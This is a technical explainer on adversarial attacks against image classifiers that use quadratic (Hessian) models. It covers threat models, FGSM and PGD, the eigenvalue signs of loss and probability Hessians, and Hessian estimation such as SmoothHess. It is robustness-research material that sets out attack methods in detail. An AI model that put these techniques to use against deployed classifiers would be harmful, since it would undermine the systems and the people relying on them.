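# Adversarial attacks from quadratic models, and how to optimise them when the Hessian is indefinite

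## What is a quadratic-model attack?

An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes a machine-learning model err. In the standard example, an attacker changes the pixel values of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and an image classifier then labels it differently. Most attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which the classifier's output changes fastest. A quadratic-model attack also uses the curvature, which is how the gradient changes with the input. The attacker approximates the classifier near the input with a quadratic function and chooses the change that minimises this function, within a size limit.

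*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for the altered inputs. Its attacks made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label a set of different photographs "ostrich". Random noise is far less effective. On handwritten digits, attacks with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (on a pixel scale from 0 to 1) left the targeted classifiers with no correct answers, whereas Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 still left 51% correct. The direction of the change therefore matters a great deal, and finding a good direction is an optimisation problem.

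Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label, by minimising a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for that label. They noted that this would give the exact answer if the loss were convex, but neural networks are not convex in general, so they found only an approximation. They used L-BFGS, a quasi-Newton method that estimates curvature from the gradients at successive points, so attacks used second-order information from the start, at least in approximate form.

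### What the attacker can see and change

A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, and can compute derivatives of its outputs. *Trust Region Based Adversarial Attack on Neural Networks* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2018) describes a black-box attacker as one who can only send a finite number of queries and observe what the model does. A quadratic model needs first and second derivatives, so attacks that use one are white-box attacks. However, adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that a change that fools one network may well fool another. An attacker without access to the target can therefore build the quadratic model on a substitute network and try the resulting attack on the target.

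Write x for the input, a list of d numbers, and δ for the change. The attacker must keep δ within a limit ε, and two ways of measuring size dominate the literature:

- The Euclidean or ℓ2 limit requires ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²) ≤ ε. The permitted changes fill a ball. The attacker may spend the whole allowance on a few pixels or spread it thinly.
- The per-pixel or ℓ∞ limit requires |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i. The permitted changes fill a box, and what happens at one pixel leaves the allowance at the others untouched.

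The same ε allows much larger changes under the per-pixel limit than under the Euclidean one. Each image in CIFAR-10, a widely used set of small colour images, has d = 3,072 values. In *Second Order Optimization for Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability*, Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020) tune their defences on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 for the per-pixel limit and ε = 0.5 for the Euclidean one. A corner of that per-pixel box is a Euclidean distance of (8/255)·√3072 ≈ 1.74 from the centre, more than three times the radius of the Euclidean ball. Every pixel value in the altered image must also stay between 0 and 1. The attacker's access, the limit on the change and the permitted pixel range together make up the threat model.

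### The score under attack

A classifier computes one number per class, the logits z₁, …, z_K, and its label is the class with the largest logit. The softmax turns logits into probabilities that sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If y is the correct class, the cross-entropy loss is L = −log p_y, which equals −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Training reduces this loss, and many attacks try to increase it. An attack can instead reduce the logit margin between y and another class j, z_y − zⱼ, which is positive while y outscores j and turns negative once the attack has worked.

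The attacker picks one such quantity as the score f and minimises it. Yao and colleagues use the margin. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothHess*, use a smoothed version of the softmax probability of the predicted class. Scores based on softmax probabilities can weaken an attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, point out that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss approaches zero as p_y approaches 1, and can become exactly zero in floating-point arithmetic. For one CIFAR-10 defence, they found that almost every entry of the gradient was zero, so the attack failed and the defence looked strong. Dividing all logits by a constant, which doesn't change the classifier's decisions, was enough to expose the weakness.

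### Gradient, Hessian and the quadratic model

The gradient g contains the d first derivatives of f at x, one for each input number, and gives the slope of f. The Hessian H is the d × d matrix of second derivatives. For a direction v of length one, vᵀHv is the curvature along v, which is the rate at which the slope in that direction changes as the input moves along v.

H is symmetric, so it has d mutually perpendicular eigenvectors, directions for which Hv = μv. The eigenvalue μ is simply the curvature along its eigenvector, and the curvature in any other direction is a weighted average of the eigenvalues. In two dimensions there are three pictures worth keeping in mind:

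- a bowl, with two positive eigenvalues, where a marble at the bottom rolls back whichever way it is nudged;
- a dome, with two negative eigenvalues, where a marble at the top rolls off on every side;
- a saddle, with one of each, like a mountain pass that is the lowest point for someone walking along the ridge and the highest for someone crossing from valley to valley.

A saddle-type Hessian is indefinite, but a single summary number may not show this. For example, *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) approximates curvature by the dominant eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian. This eigenvalue measures how sharply the loss bends in one direction, but not whether it bends the opposite way in another.

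Slope and bend together give the second-order Taylor approximation of the change in the score, the quadratic model of the title:

f(x + δ) − f(x) ≈ m(δ) = gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

The attacker minimises m(δ) over all δ within the limit ε.

Much of the literature maximises a loss L instead of minimising a score f. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts, for example, use the same expression for the loss and maximise it. Setting f = −L converts one version into the other, but it flips the sign of g and of every eigenvalue of H. Directions in which the loss curves upwards, which suit the attacker, therefore have negative curvature in the score.

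### Attacks that leave the Hessian out

Suppose H = 0, so that m(δ) = gᵀδ. Both limits then have an exact solution that fits on one line.

For the Euclidean limit, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives gᵀδ ≥ −‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂ ≥ −ε‖g‖₂. The vector δ = −εg/‖g‖₂ attains this bound, so the best change is a step of length ε in the direction opposite to the gradient.

Under the per-pixel limit, each term of the sum gᵀδ = g₁δ₁ + … + g_dδ_d can be minimised separately. The term gᵢδᵢ reaches its minimum, −ε|gᵢ|, when δᵢ has size ε and the opposite sign to gᵢ. The best change is therefore δ = −ε·sign(g), which lowers the linear model's value by ε times the sum of all |gᵢ|.

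This second formula is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) derived it by linearising the loss and wrote it as +ε·sign(∇L), which is the same formula with f = −L. They explain that such a crude step works because its effects add up over pixels. The limit on each pixel stays fixed as images get larger, but the number of terms in the sum grows, so many tiny changes can produce a large change in the output. For logistic regression, a linear classifier, FGSM is the exact worst case. When such a classifier had to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. At the same ε, a maxout network, which is not linear overall, misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits.

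A single long step can miss points of high loss when the loss surface is curved, so projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps, recomputing the gradient before each one. If a step lands outside the permitted set, PGD moves the result to the nearest point inside. Under the per-pixel limit, this projection clips each δᵢ to the range from −ε to ε, and under the Euclidean limit it shrinks δ back to length ε.

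Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argued in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that PGD is the strongest attack that uses only gradients. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points, but their final losses were tightly clustered. This led the researchers to conjecture that no other first-order attack would find much better maxima. They acknowledged that isolated higher maxima might exist where gradient methods can't reach them, and their conjecture covers only attacks that use gradients alone.

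Developers also use PGD for adversarial training, a defence in which they train the network on attacked inputs and regenerate the attacks as training proceeds. Researchers commonly test defences with AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's ensemble of four attacks, none of which computes a Hessian. The ensemble consists of two versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, another white-box attack and a black-box attack. It pushed the accuracy of 13 published models more than 10% below what their developers had reported.

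Attacks turned to gradients largely because gradients require less computation. A gradient takes one backward pass through the network, while a full Hessian has d² entries. The optimisation behind the 2013 attack was already too slow to run inside a training loop, but FGSM was fast enough to make this practical. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) still describes explicit second-order maximisation of the loss as requiring too much computation for large problems.

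### What the Hessian adds

With the Hessian term restored, the gradient of the quadratic model at δ is g + Hδ. The downhill direction therefore changes as the attacker moves away from x, and a straight step along −g does not follow it.

The best step length can also change. Along the unit direction u = −g/‖g‖₂, the model becomes m(tu) = −t‖g‖₂ + ½κt², where κ = uᵀHu is the curvature along u. If κ is positive, the model is lowest at t = ‖g‖₂/κ, and a step of length ε overshoots this point whenever it is less than ε. If κ is zero or negative, the model keeps decreasing as t grows, so the attacker uses all of ε. Teymourian and colleagues derive the same rule for steps in the sign direction. They infer the curvature by comparing the gradients before and after the step. If the gradient has weakened along the step direction, the best step may be shorter than the limit.

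Curvature also affects how small a successful attack can be. *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* (Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft, 2020) proves a lower bound for a two-class classifier with margin f(x). For any radius R, let K be the largest absolute curvature within R of x. Then any change to x that flips the decision has a Euclidean length of at least R or f(x)/(‖g‖₂ + ½RK), whichever is smaller. When K = 0, the second expression is f(x)/‖g‖₂, the distance a linear model would give. A larger K lowers the bound, which allows for shorter attacks but does not guarantee that one exists.

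PGD gets part of this benefit without a Hessian because it recomputes the gradient at every step, which lets it follow the curvature. Curvature alone is therefore a weak argument for a second-order attack. To justify its use, the Hessian has to save steps or lead to points that gradient steps miss.

As a two-dimensional example, let g = (−1, −1), let H be diagonal with entries 4 and −4, and let the step have Euclidean norm at most ε = 1. The gradient step goes to (0.71, 0.71), where the two curvature terms cancel and m = −1.41. The true minimiser is close to (0.11, 0.99), almost entirely along the direction of negative curvature, where m = −3.06.

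The entry −4 also makes the problem non-convex. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never dips below the graph, and every local minimum of a convex function is global. Along an eigenvector v with negative eigenvalue μ, the model m(tv) = t·gᵀv + ½μt² bends downwards, so it is not convex. It can fall towards both edges of the ball, and a local search can end at the wrong one. The example has a second local minimum near (0.14, −0.99), where m is only −1.07. Gradient descent on m with small steps ends there if it starts with a second coordinate below −0.25. Torop and colleagues note that the Hessian need not be positive semi-definite and that the attack is non-convex when it isn't, but that the problem can still be solved exactly inside a Euclidean ball.

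Negative curvature is most useful where the gradient vanishes. If g = 0, a first-order attack has no direction to follow, but a step of length ε along a unit eigenvector with eigenvalue μ < 0 lowers the quadratic model by ½|μ|ε². *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019) proposes a second-order attack for this situation, on the grounds that adversarial training often flattens the loss around the original examples. *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) covers the related case of a gradient path that stops at a saddle point, and adds a push along an eigenvector to restart it.

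## When is the Hessian indefinite?

The signs of the Hessian's eigenvalues depend on the score under attack as well as on the network. For the same image and the same ReLU network, the Hessian of the logit margin is zero, the Hessian of the cross-entropy loss has no negative eigenvalue, and the Hessian of a softmax probability can have eigenvalues of both signs. These results depend on both the curvature of the logits as functions of the input and the curvature of the score as a function of the logits.

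### Logits of a piecewise-linear network

A ReLU activation returns its input if that input is positive and returns zero otherwise. In a network of linear layers and ReLUs, each pattern of active and inactive ReLUs defines a region of the input space, and within a region the logits are a linear function of the input:

z(x + δ) = z(x) + Jδ

Here J is the C × d Jacobian of the logits, where C is the number of classes and row k is the gradient of the logit z_k. The formula has no second-order term, so every logit has a zero Hessian except on the boundaries between regions, which have zero volume. The logit margin therefore has a zero Hessian too, so its quadratic model reduces to gᵀδ and the best Euclidean step is the plain gradient step. An attacker who wants curvature from the logits has to smooth the network first, as Torop and colleagues do.

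A function whose Hessian is zero almost everywhere can still be nonlinear, and even nonconvex. For example, −max(0, x) has a second derivative of zero on both sides of x = 0, but it is concave because its slope drops at the kink. Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018) give a similar warning about ReLU networks in *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries*, using a sum of two step functions. The Hessian at x describes the function only in the region that contains x, and a step of length ε may leave that region.

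Bolshim and Kugaevskikh (2026) point out in *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* that every operation in the network has to be locally linear (up to a constant) for the logits to be piecewise linear. Convolutions and max-pooling meet this condition, and so does batch normalisation once training has fixed its scale and shift. Layer normalisation divides activations by their own standard deviation, and attention multiplies activations together, so a transformer with ReLU activations can still have curved logits.

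### Cross-entropy

The cross-entropy loss L = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) bends even when the logits don't. Its gradient with respect to the logits is p − e_y, where e_y has a 1 in position y and zeros elsewhere. Differentiating again gives the C × C matrix A = diag(p) − ppᵀ, where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal. Since the logits are linear within the region, the chain rule gives the Hessian of the loss with respect to the input:

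∇²L = JᵀAJ = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, derive this formula and prove that the matrix is PSD. A short proof uses the variance. Take any direction v and let u = Jv, the rates at which the C logits change along v. Then

vᵀ(∇²L)v = Σᵢ pᵢuᵢ² − (Σᵢ pᵢuᵢ)²

The right-hand side is the variance of uᵢ when class i has probability pᵢ, so it is never negative. The loss therefore curves upwards along any direction that changes the differences between logits, and is linear along any direction that changes them all equally.

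Singla and colleagues instead use the Gershgorin circle theorem, which limits how far each eigenvalue can lie from the diagonal entries. Each diagonal entry of A is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and the absolute values of the other entries in its row add up to the same number, so no eigenvalue can be negative.

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged, so A sends the vector of ones to zero. The rank of A is therefore at most C − 1, and so is the rank of JᵀAJ. Yao and colleagues give the slightly looser bound of C. For CIFAR-10, with ten classes and 3,072 input values, the loss has curvature in at most nine perpendicular directions and no curvature in at least 3,063.

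This means the exact Hessian takes little compute when there are few classes. Each logit's backward pass gives one row of J, so a ten-class network needs about ten passes, and the remaining arithmetic is on a 10 × 10 matrix. The attacker never has to store the 3,072 × 3,072 Hessian. Singla and colleagues used the same structure on ResNet-50, an image classifier with 1,000 classes, and computed the full eigendecomposition in about 4.2 seconds on a single consumer graphics card.

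### A positive Hessian can make the attack non-convex

Yao and colleagues correctly call the search for an adversarial change "saddle-free", because the loss has no negative curvature within a region. This doesn't make the search easy. An untargeted attack maximises the loss L, so it minimises the score f = −L, whose quadratic model has Hessian −JᵀAJ. This Hessian has no positive eigenvalues, so the model is a dome, possibly flat in some directions, and the attacker is looking for its lowest point inside a ball.

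A dome, like the saddle in the earlier two-dimensional example, can have a second, worse local minimum at the edge of the ball, and a local search may get stuck there.

Upward curvature of the loss makes the attack stronger but the optimisation problem harder. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) finds that, among losses with the same value and gradient at x, a more strongly curved one lets a smaller change to x succeed.

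In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong class t and minimises the cross-entropy for that class, as Szegedy and colleagues did in 2013. The label doesn't appear in A, so the Hessian is the same matrix JᵀAJ, but with a plus sign instead of a minus sign. On a piecewise-linear network, the quadratic model of this attack is convex, so any local minimum inside the ball is global.

Confusing the two signs has practical consequences. Because the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue, Yao and colleagues could use a standard Newton solver (conjugate gradients) to build a second-order attack. The attack takes a step of length ε along H⁻¹g, where g and H are the gradient and Hessian of the loss. The Newton step −H⁻¹g leads towards the minimum of a convex loss, so stepping the opposite way raises the loss. But H⁻¹ divides each component of the gradient by the curvature in that direction, which steers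 the attack away from the directions in which the loss curves upwards most.

For g = (1, 1), a loss Hessian H = diag(4, 1), and ε = 1, the step along H⁻¹g raises the quadratic model by 1.80, and the plain gradient step raises it by 2.66. The best step, near (0.97, 0.25), raises it by 3.12.

On CIFAR-10, a network kept 22.9% accuracy after an inverse-Hessian step but only 12.4% after a gradient step of the same Euclidean length. On handwritten digits the figures were 33.2% and 14.3%. Yao and colleagues suggest two causes: the Hessian's low rank creates numerical problems for the solver, and the best attack would move toward the decision boundary instead of just maximising the loss. The inverse weighting is probably another cause, and it would remain even with a perfect solver. If the rows of J are linearly independent, an exact solution of Hδ = g lowers the correct class's logit by the same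 amount relative to every rival, however close that rival is to winning. The gradient p − e_y, by contrast, gives more weight to likelier rivals.

### Removing the non-convexity with a penalty

Singla and colleagues met the same maximisation problem in a method for explaining classifiers, the Context-Aware Second-Order interpretation (CASO). CASO looks for the change to an image that raises the loss most, then displays the size of that change at each pixel as a map of which pixels matter. It replaces the hard limit on δ with penalties and maximises

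gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ − α‖δ‖₁ − β‖δ‖₂²

where g and H again belong to the loss. The ‖δ‖₁ term, the sum of the absolute changes, favours maps that use few pixels. It is concave once subtracted, so it causes no difficulty for a maximiser.

The β term counteracts the upward curvature. The smooth part of the objective has the Hessian H − 2βI, where I is the identity matrix, and its eigenvalues are μ − 2β for each eigenvalue μ of H. They are all negative exactly when β exceeds half the largest eigenvalue of H, and the problem then has a single maximum that gradient methods can find. The factor of one half arises because CASO's penalty has no ½ in front of it, while the Hessian term does. With a penalty of ½β‖δ‖₂², β would have to exceed the largest eigenvalue.

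Singla and colleagues set β to 10 more than half the largest eigenvalue. With a much smaller margin, numerical error in the eigenvalue could make the problem non-convex again. Above some threshold, the size of the margin made little difference to the maps.

With α = 0, the solution is δ = (2βI − H)⁻¹g. This divides the gradient by 20 along the most curved direction and by the largest eigenvalue plus 20 along the flat ones. If the largest eigenvalue is 200, this amplifies the gradient along the most curved direction by a factor of 11 relative to the flat ones, whereas H⁻¹g shrinks it relative to them.

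CASO's solution is the best among all changes of equal or shorter length, but the penalty determines its length. An attacker with a fixed limit ε therefore has to adjust the penalty until the length fits. Exact solvers for the trust-region subproblem do this systematically.

### Confident predictions

Singla and colleagues also tested the Hessian's effect by comparing CASO's maps for 1,000 ImageNet photographs with those of a version that leaves out the Hessian, after scaling both to the same length. The maps were similar when ResNet-50 was confident in its prediction and differed considerably when it was not. A network with some sigmoid activations, which is not piecewise linear, showed a similar trend.

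Their explanation is that with many classes and a confident prediction, the Hessian has almost rank one and its main eigenvector is almost parallel to the gradient. For example, suppose the correct class has probability p_y and each of the other C − 1 classes has the same small probability q. Then A has the eigenvalue C·q·p_y along the loss gradient p − e_y, and the eigenvalue q in C − 2 other directions. The ratio of the first to the second is C·p_y, which is nearly 1,000 for a confident ImageNet classifier but less than 10 for CIFAR-10. If only two other classes share the leftover probability equally, the ratio is about 3 however many classes there are.

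When the loss Hessian has rank one along the gradient, both terms of the quadratic model are largest in the same direction, and the best step in a Euclidean ball is the gradient step. The first step of a second-order attack on such an image is therefore no better than a gradient step. Singla and colleagues expect their results to carry over to adversarial examples, but they leave open what happens with few classes or low confidence.

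Confidence also affects the size of the Hessian, because every entry of A tends to zero as p_y approaches 1. Yao and colleagues trained a small ReLU network on CIFAR-10 until it classified every training image correctly with a loss of 0.001 or less. They report that the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian was 2.69 for the training images and 200.7 for the test images, where accuracy was 77.7%. The gradient was also smaller on the training images, with a length of 0.05 compared with 20.41 on the test images.

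### Softmax probabilities

An attacker can also minimise the probability p_k of the predicted class directly. The gradient of p_k with respect to the logits is p_k(e_k − p), and differentiating once more gives

∇²p_k = p_k[(e_k − p)(e_k − p)ᵀ − (diag(p) − ppᵀ)]

On a piecewise-linear network, the input Hessian is this matrix multiplied by Jᵀ on the left and J on the right. The product (e_k − p)(e_k − p)ᵀ can only add upward curvature along one direction, and subtracting A can only add downward curvature, so at most one eigenvalue can be positive. Two positive eigenvalues would make the curvature positive throughout a plane, but every plane contains a direction perpendicular to e_k − p, along which the curvature is zero or negative.

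Two examples with three classes show both outcomes for the first class, with eigenvalues measured in logit space:

- For p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the eigenvalues are 0, −0.06 and −0.108. The probability bends downwards wherever it bends at all.
- For p = (0.4, 0.35, 0.25), they are about 0.072, 0 and −0.116. The Hessian is indefinite.

When three or more classes have nonzero probability, the Hessian of p_k in logit space is indefinite if p_k is below ½ and has no positive eigenvalue if p_k is above ½. For a logit change u with mean ū = Σᵢ pᵢuᵢ, the curvature of p_k is p_k[(u_k − ū)² − Var(u)], which is positive when (u_k − ū)² exceeds Var(u). The ratio of (u_k − ū)² to Var(u) is largest when only the logit of class k changes. It then equals (1 − p_k)/p_k, which exceeds 1 exactly when p_k is below ½. If the rows of J are linearly independent, the Hessian in input space has the same numbers of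 positive and negative eigenvalues as the Hessian in logit space.

A successful attack must end below this threshold, because the original class can't have a probability above one half once another class is more likely. If the attack starts from a confident prediction and recomputes the Hessian along the way, its quadratic model therefore changes from a dome to a saddle.

The rank is again at most C − 1, because both parts of the formula map the vector of ones to zero. For a ten-class network, the same ten backward passes therefore give both this Hessian and the cross-entropy Hessian. The table lists the signs for each score on a piecewise-linear network, including an attack that raises the probability of a target class t.

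| Score the attacker minimises | Negative eigenvalues | Positive eigenvalues | Quadratic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin z_y − z_j | 0 | 0 | linear |
| −L for the correct class | up to C − 1 | 0 | concave |
| L for a target class | 0 | up to C − 1 | convex |
| p_y, when above ½ | up to C − 1 | 0 | concave |
| p_y, when below ½ | up to C − 2 | at most 1 | usually indefinite |
| −p_t, when p_t is below ½ | at most 1 | up to C − 2 | usually indefinite |

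### Smooth activations

Many networks use smooth activations such as softplus, SiLU or GELU, which resemble ReLU with the corner rounded off. Their logits bend too. If the score is a function φ of the logits, applying the chain rule twice gives the Gauss-Newton decomposition:

H = Jᵀ(∇²φ)J + Σ_k (∂φ/∂z_k)∇²z_k

The part with J on both sides is the Gauss-Newton term, which accounts for all the curvature discussed so far. The sum contains the curvature of each logit, weighted by how strongly the score depends on that logit. The sum is zero for piecewise-linear networks. For the logit margin, φ is linear, so the Gauss-Newton term is zero and only the sum remains.

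The logit-curvature term can have either sign. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Singla and Feizi, 2020) gives an exact formula for the Hessian of a logit, in which each hidden neuron contributes a matrix w·bbᵀ. Here b is the gradient of the neuron's input with respect to the image, and w is the second derivative of the activation, σ″, multiplied by the derivative of the logit with respect to the neuron's output. Softplus has a positive σ″ everywhere, so w is negative when increasing the neuron's output lowers the logit.

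For example, if two softplus neurons each read a different input coordinate and the logit is the first neuron's output minus the second's, the Hessian is indefinite. At x = 0, σ″ is ¼, so the Hessian has ¼ and −¼ on its diagonal. The size of the curvature also depends on σ″. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) finds that the input Hessian has larger top eigenvalues when the activation is more strongly curved.

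Singla and Feizi use bounds on these eigenvalues to apply a penalty like CASO's to the network itself instead of its quadratic model. If no eigenvalue of the margin's Hessian is below m at any input, then adding ½η‖δ‖₂² to the margin makes it convex for every η ≥ −m. If the minimiser of this sum has length exactly ε, no change in the ball gives a lower margin. They also searched for the smallest successful change, and on networks trained on handwritten digits they could prove they had found it in 44% of cases with two layers, 23% with three and 20% with four. The method needs tight curvature bounds, but the bounds can be very loose for deep networks trained without a curvature penalty.

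Bolshim and Kugaevskikh measured the ratio of the logit-curvature term to the Gauss-Newton term in small six-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10. They took derivatives with respect to layer outputs, not pixels, so their ratios are only indirect evidence about attacks. With layer normalisation, the ratio after training was 0.20 for ReLU, 0.27 for softplus, 0.36 for SiLU and 0.52 for GELU. Before training, it was 0.62 for ReLU and 2.3 for GELU.

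Without layer normalisation, the ratio for ReLU fell below 10⁻⁷, as the theory predicts. The networks with smooth activations barely learned in that setting, so their ratios are weak evidence about working classifiers. In a toy attention model with 785 parameters, the ratio between queries and keys (two of the quantities that attention multiplies together) was about 69, so the Gauss-Newton term would be a very poor approximation there.

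Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, treat the logit-curvature term as negligible. They study how far an attacker can alter the explanation of a prediction, and they write the term for the cross-entropy of class y as

Σ_{k≠y} p_k∇²z_k − (1 − p_y)∇²z_y

Their argument assumes that training has converged and that y is the most probable class, with p_y ≈ 1. All the weights in the expression are then close to zero.

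But the Gauss-Newton term shrinks at the same time. With two classes and a margin s = z₁ − z₂, the loss for class 1 has the Hessian

(1 − p₁)p₁∇s∇sᵀ − (1 − p₁)∇²s

Both terms contain the factor 1 − p₁, so high confidence makes both small without making one small relative to the other. Their relative size depends on the margin's curvature and squared slope. Mehrpanah and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which the Gauss-Newton term accounts for most of the largest eigenvalues. That evidence does not depend on p_y ≈ 1, which becomes false as an attack succeeds.

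Even a small logit-curvature term can make the Hessian indefinite. On CIFAR-10, the Gauss-Newton term is zero in at least 3,063 of the 3,072 dimensions, so any curvature there comes from the logits and can have either sign. A smooth network can therefore have an indefinite loss Hessian whose large eigenvalues are all positive. An attacker who maximises the loss benefits most from those large eigenvalues, and if they come from the Gauss-Newton term, J and p are enough to find them.

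## Where does the attacker get the Hessian?

An attacker can compute the exact cross-entropy Hessian of a piecewise-linear network with backward passes, but this Hessian doesn't include the curvature from the kinks between linear regions. Measuring that curvature takes extra gradients, or extra queries if the attacker sees only outputs.

### Hessian-vector products

An attacker rarely needs all d² entries of H. Many solvers use H only in products Hv with chosen vectors v, and automatic differentiation can compute these without forming the matrix, using double backpropagation. One backward pass gives the gradient g(x). Its dot product with a fixed vector v is a single number, gᵀv, and a backward pass through the whole calculation gives ∇(gᵀv) = Hv. One product usually takes about as much computation as two or three gradients, whatever the size of the image. Computing the full matrix takes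 one product per input value, or 3,072 products for a CIFAR-10 image.

The attacker can also compare gradients at two nearby points:

Hv ≈ [g(x + hv) − g(x)] / h

The forward difference, [g(x + hv) − g(x)] / h, takes one gradient beyond g(x). The central difference, [g(x + hv) − g(x − hv)] / 2h, takes two gradients and is more accurate on smooth functions. A large h mixes the curvature at x with the curvature further away, and a tiny h magnifies the rounding error in the gradients.

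The two methods give nearly the same answer on a smooth network but can disagree completely on a ReLU network. There, double backpropagation differentiates within a single linear region, so for every v it returns exactly zero for any logit and JᵀAJv for the cross-entropy loss.

A difference of gradients can detect the kinks. For f(x) = max(0, x) at x = −0.01, a step of h = 0.005 gives two gradients of 0, so the estimate is 0. With h = 0.02, the second gradient is 1 and the estimate jumps to 50. It then falls to 10 at h = 0.1 and to 1 at h = 1. The estimate is the average curvature over the segment from x to x + hv, where each kink adds its jump in slope divided by the length of the segment. An attacker who plans a step of length ε can use that average if h is similar in size to ε.

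In several dimensions the estimate also depends on which kinks each probe crosses. Let f = max(0, x₁ + 2x₂ − 1), with probes of length h = 0.8 starting at the origin. The probe along x₁ stops short of the kink, so the first column of the estimated Hessian is zero. The probe along x₂ crosses it, so the second column is (1, 2)/0.8 = (1.25, 2.5). The matrix is not symmetric, and averaging it with its transpose gives diagonal entries 0 and 2.5 and off-diagonal entries 0.625, with eigenvalues of about 2.65 and −0.15. Since f is convex, the negative eigenvalue is an artefact of the probing, and it can mislead an attacker who is looking for negative curvature.

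### Two ways to smooth a ReLU network

SoftPlus smoothing replaces every ReLU in the trained network with the softplus function (1/β)·log(1 + exp(βt)) and keeps the weights unchanged. The function approaches ReLU as β grows. Its second derivative is a bump of height β/4 centred on ReLU's kink, and the area under the bump is 1, equal to the jump in ReLU's slope. Double backpropagation then works as it would on any smooth network, without sampling noise.

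The drawback is that β only loosely controls the size of pixel change over which the smoothing acts. The rounded corner is roughly 1/β wide in units of the neuron's input, so the larger a neuron's weights, the smaller the pixel change needed to cross it. In a deep network, the effects of the weights compound from layer to layer.

SmoothHess, the method of Torop and colleagues, smooths the output of the network instead. It replaces f(x) with the average of f over Gaussian noise around x:

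f_Σ(x) = E[f(x + δ)], with δ drawn from N(0, Σ)

This average is infinitely differentiable even when f has kinks. Setting Σ = σ²I smooths equally in every direction, while a general covariance matrix Σ can smooth more along some directions than others. For a single ReLU, the second derivative of the average is the Gaussian density at the distance from x to the kink. It is about 0.40/σ at the kink and nearly zero a few σ away.

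A toy problem shows how the two smoothings differ. Torop and colleagues trained a small ReLU network to reproduce the function K·x₁x₂ on a square, with K equal to 5, 3, 12 and −10 in the four quadrants. At the origin, a method that weights the quadrants equally should give a mixed second derivative of 2.5, the mean of the four values. SmoothHess gave about 2.5 at every noise level except the smallest, where it picked up local irregularities in the trained network. The SoftPlus Hessian matched 2.5 only in a narrow range of β, although they varied β over five orders of magnitude.

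### The SmoothHess estimator

The obvious way to estimate the Hessian of f_Σ is to average the Hessians at many noisy points. On a piecewise-linear network this fails, because every one of them is zero. Stein's lemma, a form of integration by parts for Gaussian variables, offers a way round. In one dimension it states that

E[δ·u(x + δ)] / σ² = E[u′(x + δ)]

for a function u without jumps. With the entries of ∇f in the place of u, the right-hand side becomes the average Hessian. The gradient of a ReLU network does jump, so the lemma no longer applies and the two sides differ. Torop and colleagues prove that the left-hand side is nevertheless the quantity the attacker wants. For any function whose slope is bounded,

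∇²f_Σ(x) = E[Σ⁻¹δ ∇f(x + δ)ᵀ]

We can check the formula on max(0, x) at x = 0. The gradient is 1 where δ is positive and 0 elsewhere, so the formula gives the mean of max(0, δ), divided by σ². That is 0.40σ/σ² = 0.40/σ, which matches the Gaussian density above.

The estimator replaces the expectation with an average over samples:

1. Draw n noise vectors δ₁, …, δ_n from N(0, Σ).
2. Compute the gradient gᵢ = ∇f(x + δᵢ) at each noisy point.
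3. Average the d × d matrices Σ⁻¹δᵢgᵢᵀ to get a matrix M.
4. Symmetrise it: Ĥ = ½(M + Mᵀ).

The plain average of the gᵢ estimates the gradient of the same smoothed function. SmoothGrad already used this average to explain image classifiers, and computing it here takes almost no extra work. The attacker therefore gets estimates of both the gradient and the Hessian for a quadratic model of f_Σ from one set of gradients.

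The last step of the paper's algorithm returns M + Mᵀ, without the factor ½ that appears in the main text's formula. Anyone who copies the algorithm gets twice the Hessian. The eigenvectors and the signs of the eigenvalues are still right, but the quadratic model gives curvature twice the weight it should have relative to the gradient. Along a direction of positive curvature, the best unconstrained step is therefore half as long as it should be.

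#### Sampling noise and false negative curvature

Each sample contributes a symmetrised matrix of rank at most two. The two eigenvalues that can be nonzero are ½(aᵀb ± ‖a‖₂‖b‖₂), where a = Σ⁻¹δᵢ and b = gᵢ, so one is at least zero and the other at most zero. Almost every sample's matrix is therefore indefinite, whatever the true Hessian is, and only averaging over samples can remove the false negative eigenvalues.

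A linear score f(x) = aᵀx shows how much averaging that takes. Its true Hessian is zero, but the estimate from n samples has eigenvalues near ±½‖a‖₂√(d/n)/σ. If σ = ε/√d, the quadratic model predicts that this spurious curvature can reduce the score by up to d/(4√n) times as much as the gradient alone. For a CIFAR-10 image and a million samples, that ratio is still 0.77.

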